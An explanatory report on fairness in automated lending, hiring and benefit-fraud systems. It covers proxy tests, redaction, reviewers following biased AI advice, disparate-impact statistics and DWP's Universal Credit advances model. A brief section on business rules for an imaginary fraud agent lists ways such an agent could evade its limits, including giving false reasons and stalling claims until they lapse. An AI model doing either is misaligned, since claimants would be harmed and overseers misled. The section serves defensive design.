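To find out whether the permitted inputs reveal an attribute, an evaluator can train a second model to predict it from them:

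1. Take past cases for which the attribute is known, and keep some of them aside for testing.
2. Train a model to predict the attribute from exactly the inputs the agent receives.
3. On the test cases, calculate the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 means the inputs reveal nothing, and 1 means they reveal everything.
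4. Repeat the test with each input removed and with each input alone. Two inputs that carry the same information can cover for each other, so removing only one may change nothing.
5. Retrain the agent's scoring model with the attribute included, and see which other inputs lose influence. Those inputs were standing in for it.

The last step is necessary because an input can reveal sex without affecting the score. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, made this comparison on about 79,000 car loans from a European bank. Their model had 11 inputs besides sex, which was directly linked to marital status, occupation and income. With sex in the model, people in typically female occupations had 40% lower odds of default than people in gender-neutral ones. Without it, their odds were 46% lower, so occupation had captured a little of the effect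 of sex. The model's AUC for predicting default was 0.890 in both versions.

When Andreeva and Matuszyk also removed the proxies for sex, meaning the inputs that correlated with it, the predictions became significantly less accurate. An operator should therefore compare how much each input reveals about the group with how much it adds to the prediction, and first drop the inputs that reveal a lot but add little.

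### Does withholding an attribute help the group?

In the car-loan data, it hurt women. They missed two payments in a row less often than men (1.3% against 1.8%), and the model that knew their sex gave them credit for it. Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at unmarried applicants, since husbands often apply on behalf of married couples. At a threshold that rejected about 60% of them, the two models divided the rejections differently:

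| | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model with sex | 45% | 71% |
| Model without sex | 54% | 65% |

The bank would have little reason to notice, because the two models predict default equally well overall. A lender that rejected fewer people would see a different gap. The data cover only loans the bank had granted, so the effect on all applicants is uncertain.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues got a similar result from a simulation using public data from a large online lender. They compared three legal regimes, described in Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022). Under the first, lenders may collect sex and use it in the model. Under the second, they may collect it but not use it in lending decisions. Under the third, they may do neither.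 Bans on using sex substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. With machine learning models, the harm came from the way developers build them, because the training procedure selected and constructed different inputs when the data did not include sex.

A lender that may not use sex in decisions still has ways to reduce discrimination if it can use sex when developing its model. Kelley and colleagues did so by rebalancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and by taking sex into account when choosing the model's settings. Estimating each applicant's sex from other data reduced discrimination further, with a negligible effect on accuracy. But this deliberately recreates the attribute the lender may not use, and a court may treat using a good estimate of a person's sex much like using the person's sex.

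Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found that barring a lender from using race or sex can harm one group and help another. They studied 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made automatically in 2019. Because American law bars the platform from using either attribute, the researchers estimated both from names and addresses. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little.

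The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on its inputs, without race or sex. That model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's actual pricing showed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors. It would also have raised approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and cut them by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points.

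Restricting an attribute therefore tends to hurt groups that are safer than their other data suggest and help those that are riskier, so it is not always fair or always harmful. This reasoning assumes that the outcome data are accurate. Missed loan payments are a fairly objective record, but fraud labels can reflect skewed enforcement. When they do, withholding nationality is more defensible, although proxies will still carry part of the bias.

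### Redaction for language models

Language models usually receive whole documents, so restricting what they see depends on software that finds and deletes identifiers. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a CV-sorting tool in live use by running it on 300 CVs in which the auditors knew where every identifier was. The tool removed every email address, 87.9% of phone numbers and at least 96.6% of surnames, which left the surname on up to ten CVs. It had done worse before the auditors found a bug that stopped it from recognising names with a middle initial, so it had left names such as "Ada K. Lovelace" in the text.

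The names that this tool failed to remove did little harm. Replacing them with names that suggested another sex or ethnicity moved scores by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number, and moved at most one CV into or out of the top group. Hiding affiliations, which the tool deliberately leaves in, had about twice the effect. Because the auditors had invented the institutions on the CVs, the effect would probably be larger with famous real ones.

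Even perfect redaction of names leaves clues to ethnicity and gender in the rest of the text. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested 18 models on 4,100 anonymous CVs written for jobs in Singapore. The CVs for each job differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models identified gender and ethnicity almost perfectly, with scores for ethnicity ranging from 0.925 to 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One model's score of 0.972 changed little when the researchers removed school activities, volunteering and hobbies, but fell to 0.130 when they also removed languages.

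The order of removal makes it unclear whether deleting the languages solves the problem, because the model did not need the other clues while the languages remained. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested those clues separately, using 620 versions of 20 Australian CVs that all listed English as the only language. The versions differed in a closing section on community work and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit. When the clues were faint, they were right between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the model.

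A model can recognise a person's background without acting on it. When Chen and Xiao asked models to score candidates out of 100, minority candidates' scores differed from Anglo candidates' by less than 0.13 points. They also asked for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, but most models accepted everyone, so those decisions could not have revealed a bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, by contrast, found that models systematically favoured clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

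Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. One test in the Singapore study counts how often a group's CVs reach the top score for a job, so a candidate who falls one point short counts the same as one who falls 30 short. Chen and Xiao found that when they made models pick a winner between two CVs, the selection rates had a ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, most models called nearly every pair a tie and the disparity disappeared. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Singapore study also allowed ties in its paired comparisons. It included commercial models and clues about language, either of which could have affected its results.

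Redaction still takes little effort, and it protects applicants if names do affect the decisions of a later version of the model. But an employer can't assume that it hides anyone's background, and deleting every sentence that reveals that background would also delete evidence of leadership or experience.

### Nationality and the Universal Credit advances model

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body, asked whether DWP's advances model used nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. It closed the matter in August 2026. According to the IMA, an on-site visit and classified data had provided assurance that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

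| Fact | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DWP assured the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor | The model probably does not receive nationality as an input | Whether other inputs reveal nationality, and what "similar" covers |
| In 2024–25 the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the UK rate | Non-UK nationals faced more checks, far beyond what chance would produce | The cause of the gap |
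| Staff refused referred requests from both groups about equally often | The referrals were about equally reliable, if the staff were right | Whether staff judged both groups equally well, and how many honest people in each group faced a check |

The facts are compatible if other inputs correlate with nationality. As another partial explanation, DWP says that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so fraudulent requests may resemble honest ones from a particular group. That could explain why the model refers more people in that group, but it doesn't reduce the burden on the honest people in it.

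The ratio describes the year to March 2025, after which DWP promised to retrain the model. The IMA's final assurance came more than a year later and may concern a different version of the model. It is also narrower than the original complaint. The assurance is about advances, whereas an earlier IMA notice covered fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspended payments.

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, treats nationality as a proxy for ethnicity, while DWP says that its nationality figures cannot stand in for any protected characteristic. Neither position settles whether the model's inputs reveal nationality, but DWP could find out without publishing those inputs. It already holds claimants' nationality, because it calculated the ratio, so it could train a second model to predict nationality from the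 inputs and publish the AUC. An AUC near 0.5 would make proxies an unlikely cause, while one near 1 would mean that leaving out nationality had changed very little.

### Business rules for a fraud agent

Since restricting inputs can't guarantee equal treatment, an organisation also needs limits on what the system can do. DWP already leaves refusals of advances to staff who don't see the risk score. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their wider benefit claim. According to DWP's public record, it retrains the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities. Retraining is a weaker safeguard than suspending the model, because the model keeps running in the meantime.

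The rules below are for an imaginary agent that can pay a benefit claim, send it to staff or, in a few clear-cut cases, refuse it. This agent has more power than DWP's.

```
1. FORBIDDEN ACTION
   IF action = "stop a benefit already in payment"
   THEN block the action and alert a supervisor

2. PERMITTED GROUNDS AND REASONS
   IF action = "refuse"
      AND (ground NOT IN [duplicate claim, invalid identity number]
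           OR no stored record supports the ground)
   THEN change action to "send to staff"

3. CAP
   IF action = "refuse" AND automatic refusals today >= 50
   THEN change action to "send to staff"

4. HUMAN REVIEW
   IF action = "send to staff"
   THEN hide the agent's score and verdict from the reviewer
        AND accept no refusal without written evidence

5. STOP
   IF each group has at least 1,000 claims in the last 28 days
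      AND the 95% interval for (flag rate of B / flag rate of A)
          lies wholly above 1.25 or wholly below 0.80
   THEN switch off refusals and referrals by the agent
        AND have staff check a random sample of claims
```

For the last rule, a flag is any claim that the agent refuses or sends to staff.

| Rule | Where the organisation enforces it | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The permissions of the agent's account in the payment system | The agent gets the same result another way, for example by requesting documents until the claim lapses |
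| 2 | A program between the agent and the payment system | The agent attaches a permitted ground to a decision it reached for other reasons, or a clerk's typing error makes a valid number look invalid |
| 3 | A counter in the same program | Identical claims get different treatment in the morning and the afternoon, and a backlog delays honest claimants |
| 4 | The reviewer's screen and the decision form | Staff assume that every case in the queue is suspicious and look for grounds to refuse |
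| 5 | A scheduled check on a database that holds group data the agent cannot read | A real wave of organised fraud triggers the stop, while a group too small to reach 1,000 claims never does |

Requiring reasons for a decision mainly helps the claimant, who can dispute a stated fact. The stated reasons are poor evidence that the decision was unbiased. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, models gave plausible reasons for decisions that changed with the candidate's name.

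### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

An organisation could put all five rules in a language model's prompt, such as "Never refuse a claim without a supporting record." The model processes these rules together with the rest of its input, including documents that claimants wrote. It will usually comply, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it followed a rule 99.9% of the time, it would still break it 1,400 times in 1.4 million claims. Compliance can also depend on context. The anti-bias instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested seemed to work until the prompt contained realistic details about an employer.

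When a rule is enforced in code, the agent can only propose an action. A separate program checks the proposal before anything reaches the payment system, and no wording in a claimant's letter can change the check. Engineers can test the program on thousands of invented cases, and each case will get the same result every time it is run. For this to work, the agent must have no other route to the payment system, such as bypassing a check on the main screen by writing directly to the database.

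However, code can only check conditions that exist as data. It can confirm that the stated ground for a decision is on the list but not that it was the real ground, and it can't enforce an instruction to ignore a claimant's dialect. Such instructions have to stay in the prompt, and only testing can show whether they work. A badly written condition in code also affects everyone who meets it, whereas a model might have made exceptions.

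### When a neutral rule discriminates

Business rules can have a disparate impact of their own. Suppose the fraud agent refers 4% of both long-settled residents and recent migrants to staff. The organisation then adds a rule that also refers everyone with less than a year's address history, which covers 5% of residents and 30% of recent migrants. If the rule and the agent's referrals are unrelated, 8.8% of residents and 32.8% of migrants face a check. Migrants are 3.7 times as likely to be checked, although the agent refers both groups at the same rate and would pass an audit that tested it alone.

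Andreeva and Matuszyk point out that a ban on considering an applicant's sex is itself a neutral rule with unequal results, because it treats men and women alike but leads lenders to reject more women who are creditworthy.

Organisations should therefore test a rule as they would a model. Before launch, they can run it on past cases, count how many people in each group it affects, and measure how much fraud it finds that the agent would have missed. If the address rule finds little extra fraud, the organisation should drop it. If it finds a lot, the organisation can look for a version with a smaller disparity, perhaps by accepting a tenancy agreement or an employer's letter in place of a year's address history.

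### Does human review catch a biased recommendation?

Human review, the rule that organisations rely on most, assumes that a reviewer will notice and correct the agent's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) tested this assumption with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks in total.

In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him. In the remaining tasks, participants had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so every set of choices favored one group.

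Participants did the first task without help. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. One set favoured neither group, one moderately favoured one group, and one recommended only that group's candidates. The moderate bias matched the bias the researchers had measured in three real language models. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one other.

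| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Equal | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour the others | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Only the others | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference of their own, but they adopted the system's bias, whichever group it favored. When the bias was moderate, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted somewhat only when the bias was extreme, and even then they mostly followed the recommendations.

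Doubting the recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still much less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the system recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience did not noticeably help. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers use in unconscious-bias training. They seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied racial stereotypes about the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so this is weak support for such training.

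The experiment made it harder for reviewers to correct a system's bias than some real workplaces do. Participants came from an online panel, had little time and were not choosing future colleagues. The candidates were also equally good, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse one, and someone who sees four tasks can hardly detect a pattern. The results don't show that a recruiter would hire an incompetent candidate on a system's advice. But an agent's bias has most effect on close calls, and real reviewers who see one file at a time can't see the pattern either. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) conclude in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a later article for the Brookings Institution, that policies which simply call for a human in the loop are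 not enough.

An organisation can measure how far its reviewers follow the agent by giving them past cases in a copy of the live system, with the agent's recommendation reversed on a random half. The measure is the reviewers' refusal rate when they were shown a recommendation to refuse, minus their refusal rate when they were shown a recommendation to pay. A difference of zero means reviewers decide for themselves, and 100 points means they copy the agent. The equivalent difference between the two extreme conditions in the Washington experiment was 81 points for high-status jobs and 71 for low-status ones.

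If the difference is large, the most direct remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see any recommendation. DWP takes a similar approach by hiding the score, and it includes control cases to keep staff from assuming that every referral is suspect. The control cases offer less protection if they are a small part of the queue, because staff soon learn that most cases came from the model. Hiding the recommendation also can't correct the agent's choice of whom to refer. Even reviewers who judge every file perfectly will spend most of their time on the group the agent singled out and never see the people it passed over.

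## Monitoring live decisions for disparate impact

Adding up an agent's decisions by group reveals patterns that reviewers miss when they look at single files. Doing this regularly on live cases also catches disparities that pre-launch tests could not, such as those caused by a later change in who applies.

### The procedure

1. Log every case, including the ones the agent leaves alone. Record the date, the score, each step the agent took, the final decision, any delay and the result of any appeal, along with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and business rules.
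2. Keep group data in a separate database that the agent can't read, linked by case number. Count each person once, because ten requests from one claimant are not ten independent pieces of evidence. DWP picks one request per claimant at random.
3. Fix the groups and the comparison group before looking at any results. The largest group usually makes the best comparison because chance affects its rate least. It is only a reference point, since the agent may treat that group badly too.
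4. Calculate the risk ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the comparison group's, with a 95% confidence interval. Do this for the whole process as well as for the model, because a business rule or a reviewer can add to a disparity.
5. Set two limits in advance, one that starts an investigation and a stricter one that stops the agent.
6. Decide how often to test according to the number of cases, and use a method that allows for repeated tests.
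7. Name the person who must respond to an alarm, and set a deadline.

### The four-fifths rule and rare decisions

Suppose a fraud agent flags 1% of group A and 2% of group B. The ratio of B's flag rate to A's is 2.0, so members of B are twice as likely to face an investigation. But the agent leaves 99% of A and 98% of B unflagged, and the ratio of those rates is 98/99, or 0.99.

The same agent can therefore pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on which outcome the operator counts. American federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help decide which hiring practices to examine, though the government has since retreated from the guidelines that contain it. An evaluator divides a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group and treats a result below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact. For an adverse decision such as a flag, the equivalent upper limit is 1/0.80, or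 1.25. The agent's ratio is 0.99 for people it leaves unflagged, which passes, and 2.0 for people it flags, which fails.

The four-fifths rule is almost useless for rare flags when it is applied to the share of people not flagged. If an agent flags 1% of group A, it can flag up to 20.8% of group B, almost 21 times the rate, before the ratio of unflagged rates falls below 0.80. In hiring, the rare outcome is usually the favorable one. An agent that shortlists 4% of men and 1.5% of women rejects 96% of men and 98.5% of women, so the rejection rates look almost equal. Operators should compare the rates of whichever outcome is rarer. They should also report the difference in percentage points, because a ratio of 2.0 could mean 2% against 1% or two people in a million against one.

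The rule also doesn't adjust for sample size. If an unbiased agent selects each applicant with a 50% chance, and 100 people apply from each of two groups, the ratio of their selection rates will fall below 0.80 about 11% of the time. With a million applicants in each group, an agent that selects 50% of one and 41% of the other passes with a ratio of 0.82, although the second group gets 90,000 fewer places. The 0.80 limit isn't based on how much harm a decision can do, so an operator can reasonably set a tighter one for decisions that leave people without money for food.

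### How many cases a ratio needs

A confidence interval shows how much of a ratio could be due to chance. If the agent flags $a$ of the $n_A$ people in group A and $b$ of the $n_B$ people in group B, the 95% interval for the risk ratio $R$ runs from $R/k$ to $R\times k$, where

$$k=\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac1a-\frac1{n_A}+\frac1b-\frac1{n_B}}\right)$$

When flags are rare, the number of flags matters far more than the number of people, because $1/a$ and $1/b$ are much larger than the other two terms.

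| People per group | Flags in A | Flags in B | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

With 500 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from an agent that is somewhat harsher on A to one that flags B almost six times as often. With 10,000, the whole interval lies above 1.25, so the operator can be confident that the disparity exceeds the limit.

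A result passes only if the whole interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25, so an interval that includes 1 does not by itself show that the agent is fair. If part of the interval lies outside that range, the operator needs more data.

A minimum sample can easily be too small. The stop rule for the imaginary benefits agent required 1,000 claims from each group and an interval wholly above 1.25 or below 0.80. At flag rates of 1% and 2%, that rule would usually fail to stop the agent after 1,000 claims per group. It would need about 5,300 per group for an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. The operator could therefore use a lower threshold for starting an investigation, such as a ratio above 1.25 with an interval that excludes 1. This is close to the standard DWP uses for a "notable" and statistically significant disparity.

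### Weekly checks and false alarms

Testing every week also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an unbiased agent has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 52 in a year is $0.95^{52}$, or 7%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Staff who investigate the expected two or three false alarms a year will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

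The operator could require a p-value below 0.05/52, or about 0.001, in each weekly test. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 5%, but a moderate bias may never produce a p-value that low in any single week.

A sequential test avoids both problems by accumulating evidence in a single score. Let $\pi$ be B's share of all claims and $r$ the disparity the operator wants to detect. The score starts at 1. After each flag, the operator multiplies it by

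$$\frac{r}{\pi r+1-\pi}\ \text{ if the person is in B,}\qquad \frac{1}{\pi r+1-\pi}\ \text{ if the person is in A}$$

If the groups submit equal numbers of claims and $r=2$, a flag on B multiplies the score by 4/3 and a flag on A multiplies it by 2/3. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20.

When the agent is unbiased, half the flags fall on each group and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks the score. If the agent flags B twice as often, the alarm goes off after about 55 flags on average, or roughly 3,700 claims at flag rates of 1% and 2%.

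With these multipliers, the score tends to rise only if the agent flags B more than about 1.4 times as often as A, so the test can miss a smaller disparity however long it lasts. But flagging B even slightly more often than A raises the chance of an alarm above 5%. To keep that chance at 5% or less when B is flagged up to 1.25 times as often as A, the operator can use multipliers of 1.2 and 0.75 instead. The test then needs about 120 flags to detect that the agent is flagging B twice as often as A. To detect harm to A as well, the operator can add a second score with the groups reversed and raise both thresholds to 40, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

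Sequential tests are slow to detect a bias that starts late. With the original multipliers, the score typically falls to about 0.003 after 100 flags at equal rates, and a new bias then takes about another 100 flags to bring it back to 1. Operators usually fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. Resetting makes occasional false alarms inevitable, so the operator raises the threshold to make them rare. At a threshold of 1,000, false alarms occur at least 1,000 flags apart on average, and the monitor detects a doubling within about 120 flags of its start.

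### Monitoring without group data

Many organisations don't know the ethnicity, religion or disability of the people their agents decide about. The simplest solution is to ask them on a voluntary form and keep the answers from the agent. But people who expect discrimination may not answer.

Suppose there are 10,000 people in each group, and the agent flags 100 in A and 200 in B. In both groups, 80% of unflagged people answer the survey. Among flagged people, 80% answer in A but only 40% in B. The flag rate among respondents is then 80 in 8,000 for A and 80 in 7,920 for B, so the disparity almost disappears. The overall response rate looks healthy at almost 80%, but only 53% of flagged people answered, so an organisation should check their response rate separately.

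If a survey fails, the operator can estimate group membership. A common method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial mix of people with the applicant's surname and the racial mix of the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with the surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in the neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to B rise from 40:60 to 120:60, a probability of 67%. The method assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

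Errors in estimating group membership usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a system flags 1% of group A and 2% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the method classifies 80% of each group correctly. The people classified as A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their flag rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.2%. The rate for people classified as B is 1.8%, so a true ratio of 2.0 appears as 1.5. If B is only a tenth of the population, most people classified as B actually belong to A, and the ratio falls to 1.27.

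An operator who knows the error rates for assigning people to groups can work backwards to the true flag rates, but only if errors are unrelated to flags within each group, which they often aren't. If the agent is harsher on people in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to B, it flags the members of B who are easiest to identify, and the estimates can exaggerate the gap. Surnames also distinguish some groups poorly, such as Black Caribbean and white British people. The operator should check the method on a sample of people whose group it knows, and compare the errors for flagged and unflagged people.

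Privacy law limits both approaches. In Britain, data on ethnicity, health and religion have extra protection, and a guess about someone's ethnicity can count as such data. A provision for equality monitoring lets organisations use the data for that purpose, but not to make decisions about individuals. An operator should keep estimates away from both caseworkers and the agent, publish only totals, and delete individual estimates once it has calculated the totals.

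### Control samples

With group data alone, an operator can compare flag rates. Comparing errors also requires outcomes, which investigators normally learn only for the people the agent flags.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the detector missed 10 frauds among the 960 claims it didn't flag. If the operator assumed it had missed none, the estimated false positive rate would hardly change, from 30/980 to 30/990. But the detector would seem to catch every fraud when it catches only half. The operator would also underestimate how common fraud is in each group, and so couldn't tell whether a higher flag rate reflected more fraud.

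To solve this, the operator should send staff a random sample of unflagged cases from each group, mixed with flagged ones so that staff can't tell them apart. The sample must be random because picking suspicious-looking cases would bring back the bias of past enforcement. These checks burden people who aren't under suspicion, so the operator should keep the checks quick and continue payments during them.

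Measuring rare fraud requires large samples. When about 1% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, checking 500 would reveal about five frauds, a result compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%. Comparing two groups' rates of missed fraud would take thousands of checks, probably spread over a year or more.

### DWP's fairness assessment

Britain's advances model is a useful case because DWP has published results for a live system, though it did so under pressure. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department was already running a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. An internal assessment then found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment under freedom of information rules,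 and Computer Weekly reported the findings in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department committed to publishing its analysis, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

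The July 2025 assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and uses two measures. "Risking disparity" compares how often the model referred each group to staff as high-risk. "Outcome disparity" compares how often staff then refused the referred requests. DWP treats a refusal as confirming that the referral was correct. It always used the largest group as the comparison and called any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 notable.

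| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
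| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio except the 0.97 differed significantly from 1. DWP urges caution about the results for claimants aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data.

Age, which DWP could calculate from dates of birth, was the only protected attribute it tested. It also tested nationality, couples and reported illness as extra characteristics. Universal Credit has an optional equality questionnaire, but DWP uses the answers only when at least 70% of people complete it, and too few of the claimants whom the model referred had done so. Applying the threshold to referred claimants is sensible, since an overall response rate can hide a gap like the one in the survey example. But it meant that DWP published nothing on race, sex, disability or religion, or on combinations such as older women.

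DWP calls two ratios consistent, and the outcome "good", when both are above 1 or both are below 1. The results for couples and people with an illness met this standard, but it doesn't measure how far each ratio is from 1. Staff refused couples' referred requests only 0.24 times as often as single claimants', a worse result than the 0.58 that helped persuade DWP to retrain the model for older claimants. Couples get fewer referrals than single claimants, but judging by staff decisions, a much larger share of those referrals are unnecessary. DWP would have noticed this if it had looked at each ratio separately.

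The choice of comparison group also affected which ratios counted as notable. Claimants aged 45–54 had a notable referral ratio of 1.35 against the 35–44 group, but their ratio against the 25–34 group would have been 1.19 (1.35/1.13), which is not notable.

DWP withholds the actual referral rates, but its ratios limit how high they can be. The model can't refer more than 100% of claimants aged 66 and over, so it can't refer more than about 2% (1/49.24) of those aged 35 to 44, or more than about 5.7% of those aged 55 to 65. These limits are approximate because the oldest group is small. DWP was right to compare referrals, because if it had compared the shares of requests that the model did not refer, the 55–65 group would have passed the four-fifths rule with a ratio of at least 0.96.

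DWP calculated that the model does 2.9 times better than a random sample, which it made by combining random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP took the same percentage of each type, which makes the sample representative of all requests. If half the sample had been high-risk, its fraud rate would have been at least half the model's, and the model could not have done more than twice as well.

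If so, the share of fraud that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. The ratios imply that it refers less than about 6% of requests overall, so it catches at most about a sixth of the fraud that staff would find by checking everyone. The assessment doesn't break down control-sample results by age or nationality, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others.

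DWP concluded that it remained "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model. It cited the human decision on every referral, the typical one-day delay and the model's effectiveness. It also admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to repeat the analysis after retraining the model.

### The critics and the retraining

Critics attacked both the missing data and the benefits of the model. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as Trendall reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). That overstates the problem, because DWP could survey referred claimants after their cases close or estimate group membership. Sex is the easiest characteristic to estimate, since first names indicate it for most people. But Amnesty is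 right that a lack of data is not evidence of equal treatment.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the model achieves enough to be proportionate. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused, or around £700 per refusal. The department added that its wider controls had prevented far more fraud, but this does not show how much the model contributed. Big Brother Watch, which had seen earlier internal analyses, wanted DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. DWP kept the model running while it planned the retraining.

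The weekly checks began because of bias involving older claimants, yet in the 2024–25 results the model still referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the comparison rate. Frequent monitoring evidently did not lead to an effective correction, so an alarm needs a named person to act on it and a deadline.

In April 2026, according to Trendall, DWP was expected to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A retrained model can catch more fraud without treating groups more equally. The retraining has made the model fairer if the ratios in the table, recalculated for requests that the new version scored, have moved closer to 1.

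In October 2026, an MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. DWP did not give these figures, replying that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The department evidently does not count a check on an advance as a fraud investigation. Anyone who writes a monitoring requirement should therefore define its scope by what happens to the claimant, such as a delay or a demand for documents.

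Targeted Case Review, a larger programme that checks whether people already on Universal Credit are getting the right amount, may soon need the same scrutiny. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked in 2024–25, below the 24% that DWP expected, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Big Brother Watch says that DWP expects to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. At the 2024–25 rate, about 1.6 million of them would go through a review that finds no error. Comparing groups is easiest during the test, because DWP can still assign some reviews at random and measure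 the model against them.

### New York's annual audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require a test for age, although Bone and colleagues found age penalties in language models.

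*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" over the law's first two years. The responsible agency had misrouted complaints and only superficially reviewed the audits that employers posted. Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, but these penalties do little to deter employers if the agency doesn't find violations. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

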